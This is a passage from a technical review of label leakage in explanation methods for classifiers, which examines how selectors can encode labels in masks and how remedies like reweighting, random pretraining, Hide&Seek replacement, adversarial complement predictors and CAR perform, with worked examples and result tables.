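Random masks are independent of both the text and the label. When weighting examples, Bai and colleagues require masks to be independent only of the label, because they consider independence from both intractable. They also acknowledge that assumption 3 may fail. If Q is meant to represent random masks, the assumption is almost bound to fail, because an attention layer computes each mask from the text.

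Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the same weights against misleading features such as image backgrounds. Their derivation makes it clear what the weights leave alone. With the mask in place of the background, it gives

Q(x | y, m) = P(x | y, m)

Weighting breaks the link between mask and label, but within each class, it keeps whatever link there was between mask and text.

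That link can be enough for the selector to encode the label. Suppose a hard selector shows the predictor "and" from every positive review and "the" from every negative one. Nearly every review contains both words, at varying positions. The mask records only the selected word's position. If the selector picks the seventh word about as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, P(y | m) is 0.5 for that mask. If the same holds for every other position, all the weights are 1 and weighted training is the same as ordinary training. The predictor then learns that "and" means positive, whereas a predictor trained on random masks would give a 50% chance of a positive label for either word.

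Weighting can therefore remove a code that depends on which positions the selector picks, but it can miss one that depends on which words the selector picks. The four-letter experiment is a favourable test for weighting because each letter has its own place in the mask, so the code is visible in the positions.

Puli and colleagues found a related problem. Even after weighting, a model can exploit features that mix the label with the background, so they add a penalty to discourage this. In one test, they coloured images of the digits 0 and 1 so that 90% of red images had one label and 90% of green images had the other. When the labels are equally common, the weights are 0.56 and 5, as in the example above. They then reversed the colours for the test images. Ordinary training reached 10% accuracy, while weighting with the penalty reached 75%, the best possible without using colour. However,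 the colours stayed fixed during training, whereas a selector can change its masks in response to the predictor.

### Estimating a probability that keeps changing

The weights require an estimate of P(y | m). For the toxic comments, the words and labels were fixed, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate the probabilities once, before training the classifier. With an attention layer, the probabilities change whenever the layer does. Bai and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier alongside the model and alternate between updating the two. One round could run as follows:

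1. The attention layer computes masks for a batch of reviews.
2. The separate classifier learns to predict the labels from the masks alone.
3. Its predictions supply P(y | m), and so the weight of each review.
4. The attention layer and the predictor learn from the weighted loss.

The weights are wrong if the separate classifier lags behind the selector. Suppose the classifier has learned that 60% of the reviews showing A are positive, but the selector has since changed so that 90% are. Positive reviews then get a weight of 0.83 and negative ones 1.25, so out of 100 reviews showing A, the 90 positive ones count as 75 and the 10 negative ones as 12.5. After weighting, 86% of the reviews showing A are still positive, so the predictor can still use most of the code.

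A late correction can also create the opposite code. If the true share has gone back to 50% while the classifier still predicts 90%, the negative reviews count nine times as much as the positive ones. The predictor learns to associate A with negative reviews, and training then pushes the selector to show A in them. In principle, the predictor and selector could keep reversing the code indefinitely.

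Reweighting can also fail if the classifier memorises which label goes with each mask. Its estimate of P(y | m) is then close to 1 for every training example, so all the weights are close to 0.5 and the reweighting corrects nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by predicting each example's label with a classifier trained on other examples. Puli and colleagues take a similar precaution, but the alternating procedure that Bai and colleagues describe has no such step.

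Even accurate weights can lose their effect on a flexible network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. The effect also faded when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases.

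Their explanation starts from the result that once a linear classifier gets every training example right, further training moves its boundary towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account that also covers weights optimised along with the model. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, each restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Stopping training early also helps, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the training dynamics behind this.

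In an attention model, a flexible predictor may learn "A means positive" and memorise the ten exceptions. Its loss on all 100 reviews is then close to zero, so giving the exceptions nine times the weight has little effect. A simple predictor can't memorise the exceptions, so they keep pulling its estimate for A back towards 50%. This may be why Bai and colleagues found that weighting works more stably with simple predictors, although they don't explain the finding.

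### Attention to the four letters after each remedy

Bai and colleagues applied both remedies to the classifier from the four-letter experiment.

| Encoder | Remedy | Reviews | A | B | C | D | Four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling | Pretraining | positive | 0.0% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Sum pooling | Pretraining | negative | 0.0% | 0.4% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Sum pooling | Weighting | positive | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
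| Sum pooling | Weighting | negative | 3.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| RCNN | Pretraining | positive | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| RCNN | Pretraining | negative | 2.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 15.7% |
| RCNN | Weighting | positive | 6.7% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 2.1% | 20.5% |
| RCNN | Weighting | negative | 4.6% | 1.8% | 12.5% | 1.9% | 20.8% |

They conclude from the lower attention to the letters that both remedies worked. The total variation distance between the classes is better evidence, because a constant share of attention carries no code. Treating the five words as one position again gives these distances:

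| Encoder | Untreated | Pretraining | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling | 93.1% | 17.9% | 3.0% |
| RCNN | 83.0% | 13.1% | 2.6% |

With the RCNN, pretraining does better on average attention to the letters, and weighting does better on the difference between classes. Averaged over the classes, the letters get 9.2% of the attention after pretraining and 20.7% after weighting, but the class difference is five times as large after pretraining. After weighting, the letters get almost the same attention in positive and negative reviews, as one would expect, because the weights respond only to masks that predict the label. With sum pooling, weighting does better on both measures.

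Part of the class difference after pretraining may be harmless, since a letter can take up attention when the opening words of a negative review are unhelpful. Weighting, by contrast, directly targets the link between mask and label, so a small class difference shows that it achieved its immediate aim, but not that the highlighted words are the right ones.

Neither table would show a code among the five word positions. A selector could favour the first word in positive reviews and the fifth in negative ones without changing the letters' shares. Averaging over ten runs could also hide a code if C stood for positive reviews in one run and negative reviews in another. The untreated runs all used the letters in the same way, but the weighted runs might not, because weighting works against whichever link forms first.

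Bai and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy, which would have been a useful check. If the remedy stops the attention weights from carrying information about the rest of the review, accuracy should fall to roughly what is possible from the first five words alone. A much higher accuracy would suggest that the weights still carry that information.

### Post-hoc accuracy on reviews and images

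Bai and colleagues also applied each remedy to the version of L2X whose selector receives the classifier's output. The table gives the post-hoc accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | IMDB, 10 words | Yelp, 5 words | MNIST, 3 or 8, 25 pixels | Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 85.6% | 82.3% | 98.2% | 58.6% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 87.4% | 80.4% | 75.6% |
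| L2X | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| L2X given the output | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| L2X given the output, pretraining | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| L2X given the output, weighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| AIL | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

The gradient method picks the inputs with the largest gradients, and LIME tests how the output responds to changes in the input. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020) introduces AIL, which trains its selector so that a second predictor can't recover the classifier's output from the parts of the input left out. Its developers expect this to make the masks uncorrelated with that output. AIL has an advantage here because it also uses the classifier's gradients.

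L2X given the output is the right baseline for both remedies, because all three methods use the same information. Weighting improved on it in all four tests, by between 4.9 and 45.5 percentage points. Pretraining improved on it by more than weighting did on the two review datasets, but lost 28.6 points on MNIST, where it had the lowest score in the table. On Yelp, weighting only brought the score back to about the level of ordinary L2X.

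Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the random masks in pretraining, which leave more useful evidence in a review than in an image. Suppose a 3 and an 8 differ mainly in 40 of the 784 pixels. If each pretraining mask shows 25 random pixels, about a quarter of the masks show none of those 40, and the average mask shows 1.3 of them. Weighting avoids this problem because the predictor trains on the masks that the selector produces.

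They also suggest that pretraining does worse on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST because the digits are placed randomly while the clothes are well aligned. But the makers of MNIST centred its digits, so variation in handwriting may matter more than placement. The number of pixels could matter too. With 64 random pixels instead of 25, only about 3% of masks would miss all 40 important pixels.

Weighting may do less well on text because the separate classifier receives only positions. In an image, a position identifies a particular pixel, so the masks reveal most codes. In a review, the same position can hold any word, so a code based on "and" or on the unknown-word token would barely affect the weights. Giving the separate classifier the selected words as well would not solve this, because weighting would then also remove the real evidence in words such as "superb".

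The results are good evidence that the remedies changed which parts the selector picks. On IMDB, L2X scored no better than chance when it was given the output, and both remedies raised its score above 94%. Since the classifier never trained with these selectors, the words they pick must affect it in the right direction.

The score alone doesn't show whether there is a code, though. The gradient method has no jointly trained predictor that could help form a code, yet it reached only 58.6% on Fashion-MNIST. Pretraining removes the conditions in which a code forms, so its 66.3% on MNIST probably reflects a poor predictor. A selector with a high score could still be using a code, with nine words as evidence and the position of the tenth as a signal.

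A single match proves little, because with two classes a meaningless selection will match about half the time. Bai and colleagues give the example of a negative review of a film version of *Macbeth*, which the classifier wrongly labelled positive. Ordinary L2X selected "is was a vacant effort", which counted as a failure because the classifier predicted "negative" from those words. L2X given the output selected words such as "and" and "Aussie", and the classifier's prediction of "positive" from them counted as a success.

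## Closing the channel by other means

Random masks and reweighting change what the predictor learns from. Other remedies remove something else that a code depends on, such as the default tokens, the visible gaps, or the ability of the predictor and selector to converge on an arbitrary signal.

### Barring default tokens from attention

The simplest remedy is to set the score of every padding and default token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, these tokens get zero weight, and the weights on the other tokens still add up to 1. In the four-letter classifier, the letters would get no weight and the layer would divide its attention among the five words.

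It matters that this happens before the softmax. If the softmax runs over all nine positions and the letters' weights are set to zero afterwards, the words keep the same total weight. In Bai and colleagues' RCNN models, that total was 83% in positive reviews and 15% in negative ones, so the predictor could still tell the classes apart by the size of the word vectors it receives.

A selector barred from some positions can still encode the label in its choice among the rest. A hard selector that shows one of nine positions can convey up to 3.2 bits. With the four letters barred, it can convey up to 2.3 bits, and the label needs only one. For example, the selector could show the first word of positive reviews and the fifth word of negative ones. When L2X selects ten of 400 positions and the review's words fill 231 of them, barring the padding reduces the mask's capacity from 64.5 bits to about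 56.

A model can also move its code to punctuation. One could bar attention to punctuation too, and then to common words, but "not" is a common word and often matters to the verdict. In pretrained transformers, barring separators has another drawback, because idle heads would have to attend to something else.

By contrast, it is hard to think of a reason for a text classifier to attend to padding, so blocking that attention does almost no harm and removes one of the easiest carriers of label information.

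### Filling the gaps with real values

L2X and INVASE put a fixed value in place of every hidden feature, so the predictor can see where the gaps are. Hide&Seek, the 2026 method by Ellinson and colleagues, fills them with values from the data instead. It trains two networks together, in four steps:

1. A selector called Hide reads the input x and gives each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1.
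2. For each feature, the program draws a replacement x̂ from the values that this feature takes in the training data.
3. It blends the two: z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂.
4. A predictor called Seek outputs the label from z.

A mask value of 1 keeps the original feature and 0 replaces it completely. Because z changes smoothly with m, the gradient reaches the selector without the approximations that hard selection usually requires. The loss adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

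−log P(y | z) + (λₜ / d) Σ mⱼ, with λₜ = (t / T)² λₘₐₓ

Here P(y | z) is the probability that Seek gives to the correct label, d is the number of features, t is the current pass through the data and T is the total number of passes. The penalty starts near zero, so the networks learn to predict before they are pushed to use fewer features. With this schedule, Hide&Seek found 98% of the relevant features on average over six synthetic tasks, compared with 78% when the penalty grew linearly.

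Ellinson and colleagues also prove that a fixed filler can give a misleading selection a lower loss. Their theorem covers any feature that affects the label only through the range it falls in, such as a temperature that matters only as "warm" or "cold". As in the café example, the selector can hide the feature whenever it falls in one chosen range without making the predictions worse. Hiding the feature avoids the penalty for selecting it, so this solution has a lower loss than one that always shows the feature.

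The selector can choose the most common range. The rate at which it can wrongly leave out the feature is therefore at least

max over k of P(X ∈ Aₖ)

where the Aₖ are the ranges. If 70% of days are warm, the explanation can omit temperature on 70% of days. The bound concerns what joint training with a fixed filler can reach. It doesn't say that training will get there, nor that nothing worse is possible, and it isn't a bound on Hide&Seek's own errors.

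The theorem also covers a case that Jethani and colleagues' second lemma leaves out, in which doctors always use the same X-ray but read it in opposite ways depending on the troponin level. With a fixed filler, the selector could still hide troponin whenever it was normal, and the predictor could determine from the filler which reading to use.

Random replacement discourages this trick. Suppose half of all days are warm, and the selector hides the temperature on those days. The replacements come from the whole year, so half of the warm days now look cold. When Seek receives a cold temperature, the day was actually warm one time in three. Seek therefore often applies the wrong rule, which raises the loss and pushes the selector to show the temperature.

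### How often Hide&Seek finds the switch

Ellinson and colleagues tested this on the three synthetic tasks with a switch feature. Only the sign of the switch matters, and both signs are equally likely, so the bound is 50%. In the median of 20 runs, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both selected the switch in 100% of examples, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X.

INVASE's other scores fit the predicted code closely. It found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features in the three tasks. In the first task, one branch has five relevant features and the other has three. A selector that misses only the switch, and only in the five-feature branch, finds four of five features half the time and all of them the other half, which averages 90%. In the second task, missing the switch only in the three-feature branch gives 83%. In the third, both branches have five relevant features, so missing the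 switch in either one gives 90%. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected the missed switches by hand, INVASE's scores rose to at least 99.8%.

They then repeated the tasks with correlated features. The table shows how often each method selected the switch, averaged over one run of each task.

| Correlation | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 100% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
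| 0.1 | 99.9% | 100% | 5.9% | 55.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 100% | 78.8% | 57.1% |
| 0.9 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 84.4% | 55.5% |

INVASE's 5.9% shows that the misidentification rate can far exceed 50%. The predictor can infer the switch from the rest of the selection, as in the troponin example, so the selector can omit the switch nearly every time.

Hide&Seek is also fast. It took about five seconds to train and produce explanations on the synthetic data, while REAL-X took over a minute. Beyond finding the switch, its results are mixed. With features from credit records, Hide&Seek had the best F1 score on all three switch tasks, at 74, 81 and 71, compared with 57, 74 and 62 for INVASE. On one task without a switch, however, it found only 67% of the relevant features and 26% of its selections were irrelevant, while INVASE made no mistakes. INVASE also did better on one of the switch tasks when the researchers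 added 89 noise features to the synthetic data, with an F1 score of 84 against 70.

### Marginal and conditional replacements

Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately, from the feature's marginal distribution. This can produce combinations of values that never occur in real data, and a predictor could learn to recognise them.

Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither is related to the label. The selector keeps both in negative examples and replaces one in positive examples. The two then differ in half of the positive examples and in none of the negative ones. A predictor that answers "positive" when they differ and "negative" when they match is right 75% of the time.

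To prevent this, Ellinson and colleagues would ideally draw the hidden features from their *conditional* distribution given the visible ones:

x̂_hidden ~ P(X_hidden | x_visible)

The hidden feature would then always match its visible twin. Sampling from this distribution is difficult, though, so they sample from the marginal distribution instead and argue that a predictor would have to learn how all the features relate to one another before it could exploit the mismatches. The results with correlated features support this for the switch. They also tried *knockoffs*, artificial features that imitate the correlations in the data. Knockoffs did slightly worse or no better on five of the six tasks and clearly worse on the sixth, where using them found 89% of the relevant features instead of 98%. The theory of knockoffs assumes that the choice of features to replace doesn't depend on the data,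 but a selector's choice does.

The same dependence is also a problem for conditional draws. A small example suggests that Ellinson and colleagues go too far when they argue that leakage becomes impossible once the predictor's inputs have the same distribution as the original data. The data are the results of tossing a red coin and a blue coin, and the label is the red result. The selector always replaces the red result with a new toss. It also replaces the blue result with a new toss, unless the blue result matches the original red one.

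The predictor's input looks like two ordinary coin tosses, and it can't distinguish original results from new ones. Blue is connected to the label only through the selector's choice, yet it now matches the label 75% of the time, half the time because the selector kept it and another quarter because the new toss happened to match.

Random replacement hides the gaps, but the selector can still encode the label by choosing when to show a real value. This code now gives less accurate predictions than the red coin, which would let the predictor be right every time. Training will therefore normally lead the selector to show the red coin, unless the penalty on selected features is very high. With a visible gap, the selector could have signalled the label perfectly without ever showing the red coin, for example by showing the blue coin for heads and nothing for tails.

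### A constant token replaces itself

The replacement formula has a useful consequence for default tokens. Suppose position j holds the same token, with value c, in every example. Every possible replacement for that position is also c, so

zⱼ = mⱼ c + (1 − mⱼ) c = c

whatever the mask value is. The predictor can't read mⱼ from zⱼ, so the selector can't use that position to signal anything. The only part of the loss that still depends on mⱼ is the penalty, which pushes it towards zero. In the four-letter experiment, Hide&Seek would therefore remove the letters both as carriers of a code and from the explanation. The same goes for a separator that is always in the same place, or for a corner pixel that is black in every image.

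It doesn't apply fully to padding. Position 300, for example, holds padding in a short review and a word in a long one, so a word may replace a padding token, and the predictor can detect the difference.

The argument also holds only if each position has its own mask value, as in Hide&Seek. In a softmax, putting 70% of the weight on A leaves 30% for the words. If those weights served as the mask values, the words would mostly be random replacements, and the predictor could estimate the weight on A from how garbled the text was.

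Fractional masks are a further problem for text. If a feature can only be 0 or 1, a predictor that receives 0.3 can detect that the value is a blend. Similarly, a blend of two word vectors usually matches no word. Ellinson and colleagues make their argument against leakage for masks of zeros and ones, and their experiments use images and tables of numbers. Whether the method would prevent codes in a text classifier is an open question.

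### An opponent that reads the leftover words

An older approach leaves the gaps visible but adds a network that works against the selector. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector then minimises

Lₚ + λ · max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0)

plus the usual penalties for long or broken-up selections. Lₚ is the predictor's loss on the selected words, L꜀ is the complement predictor's loss on the leftover words, and h is the margin by which the leftover words should do worse. Under the comma-and-full-stop code, both losses are close to zero, so the selector pays a penalty of about λh. The complement predictor also sees the gaps, so a code in their positions helps it as much as it helps the predictor.

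The opponent helped most when the selector also received the predicted label. On beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, the share of selected words that fell in passages people had marked rose from 68% to 86%, while accuracy fell by only about one point. On reviews of appearance alone, accuracy from the leftover words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. People who saw only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the 2016 design.

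But 73.6% still indicates a lot of leftover evidence, since a classifier with no words scored 51.3%. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection meeting all their conditions is the best solution to the training objective, but they don't prove that every dataset has such a selection. For example, if a review praises the beer in every sentence, selecting eight words would still leave evidence in the rest.

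*Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* applies a similar idea to explaining an existing classifier. Its method, AIL, alternates between two updates. The first trains a predictor on the features chosen by a selector and an opponent on the rest, both to reproduce the classifier's output. The second trains the selector to lower the predictor's loss and raise the opponent's. The selector also receives the classifier's output.

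Some of the clearest evidence that the opponent matters comes from removing it. The table shows how often each network reproduced the classifier's output on film reviews, with ten words selected.

| | Original classifier, selected words | Newly trained network, selected words | Original classifier, leftover words | Newly trained network, leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With opponent | 98.5% | 98.7% | 59.1% | 81.8% |
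| Without opponent | 78.3% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

Without the opponent, a network trained on the selections can decode them almost perfectly, while the original classifier, which never saw them in training, often can't. Deleting the selected words also hardly affects the original classifier. This would be expected if the selection mostly encoded the answer. With the opponent, the two networks agree.

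The AIL paper describes its objective only as one that "encourages" the mask to be independent of the output. On handwritten 3s and 8s, a newly trained network could still identify the digit from the leftover pixels 99.7% of the time. The selector can remove only 25 of 784 pixels, so its opponent can almost always identify the digit from the rest, and the opponent's loss gives the selector little guidance.

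### Redundant evidence and complementary evidence

Bai and colleagues, who include some of AIL's developers, object that rewarding a gap between selected and leftover features can favour the wrong features. In their example, an input contains two useful features, a and b, and a duplicate of each, a′ and b′. Because a and b complement each other, they are the best pair to show, but selecting them leaves behind a′ and b′, which are just as informative.

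Suppose *a* matches a two-class label 90% of the time and *b* matches it 80% of the time, independently of each other given the label. The selector may pick two features.

| Selected | Information in the selection | Information left behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits | 0 bits |
| a and a′ | 0.53 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.25 bits |

AIL's basic objective is the gap, so selecting a and a′ together scores better, although a′ adds nothing. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the result depends on the settings. With a margin of 0.2 bits, the redundant pair scores better when λ is above about 0.5.

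Bai and colleagues don't test how often this happens, and AIL scored higher than either of their own remedies on three of the four datasets. Still, this could realistically happen in text, because reviewers repeat themselves. If a reviewer calls the acting "superb" twice and the plot "gripping" twice, an explanation consisting of both instances of "superb" leaves out half the reasons for the verdict.

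### Rival selectors for each class

Chang and colleagues' method, CAR, uses a different adversarial setup to find evidence for each class separately. To find evidence for "positive", one selector extracts words from positive reviews and another extracts words from negative ones. A third network, the *discriminator*, is trained to identify which selector the words came from. Both selectors are trained to make it answer "positive review".

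The rival can copy any choice that doesn't depend on real evidence. Suppose the selector extracts the default token A from every positive review. The rival can extract A from every negative review too, so the discriminator does no better than chance. Now suppose "superb" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. The selector can extract it from 20% of the positive reviews, but the rival can extract it from only 2% of the negative ones. If the classes are equally common, an extracted "superb" has a 20/22, or 91%, chance of coming from a positive review. The selector therefore does better with "superb" than with A.

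Chang and colleagues conclude that CAR won't learn the comma-and-full-stop code. Their proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class, so it doesn't cover codes that depend on word order. The rival could in principle copy those codes too, but only if it keeps up with the selector during training.

CAR's extracts matched human annotations better than the 2016 design's did in five of six tests on beer and hotel reviews. For the appearance of beers, CAR's overlap with the annotations was 59.9, compared with 56.2 for the 2016 design. For aroma, CAR did much worse, at 40.1 compared with 57.3. The researchers suggest that people had marked passages containing both praise and criticism, whereas CAR selects only one or the other. An explanation like this can therefore give a one-sided view of the text even if it doesn't encode the label.

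These methods date from 2019 and 2020, and A2I (Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea of an opponent. Ellinson and colleagues' 2026 comparison included none of these methods, so it doesn't show whether hiding the gaps works better than adding an opponent.

### Constraining the selector and predictor

The remaining methods add no opponent. They try to make a private code harder to develop.

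FR ("folded rationalization"), a 2022 method by Wei Liu and colleagues, uses one encoder for both the selector and the predictor. This encoder processes the full text when the model selects words and the extract when it predicts the label. In an ordinary design, the predictor's encoder processes only extracts, so it may never learn what the other words mean. A shared encoder learns this from the full text, which makes it easier for the model to predict the label from a word like "superb" instead of a comma. But sharing doesn't rule out a punctuation code, because the encoder must still give commas and full stops different vectors, and a small output layer can still learn to map one to each label.

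Storek and colleagues instead add noise between the selector and the predictor during training, so that the predictor can't rely on receiving exactly what the selector chose. Suppose a selector sends A or B, and noise swaps the letter 20% of the time. The predictor can then be right only 80% of the time. But if the selector can send the same letter five times, a predictor that goes by the majority would be right 94% of the time, provided the noise affects each letter independently. A selector that can repeat itself can therefore partly overcome the noise, which works best against codes that depend on a single token.

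A2R, a 2021 method by Mo Yu and colleagues, targets a related failure called *interlocking*, in which the selector and predictor can settle on a poor selection even when that selection doesn't encode the label. If a selector starts by extracting "yellow" from beer reviews, the predictor learns to use colours and never learns what "thick lacing" means. Selecting "thick lacing" then raises the loss, so training pushes the selector back to "yellow".

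A2R adds a second predictor that receives the whole text through soft attention. Every word gets at least a little weight, so this predictor can learn from "thick lacing" even while the selector extracts something else. Training also keeps the two predictors' outputs close, which passes what the second predictor has learned to the first.

This helps with interlocking, but it could make label encoding easier. The added predictor receives fractional attention weights and trains together with the layer that sets them. Bai and colleagues' network learned to use A, B, C and D as a code under the same conditions. If the added predictor learned such a code, its predictions would be accurate for the wrong reason, and training would push the other predictor to match them. Barring default tokens would remove the easiest version of the code, but the added predictor could still learn one from the weights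 on ordinary words.
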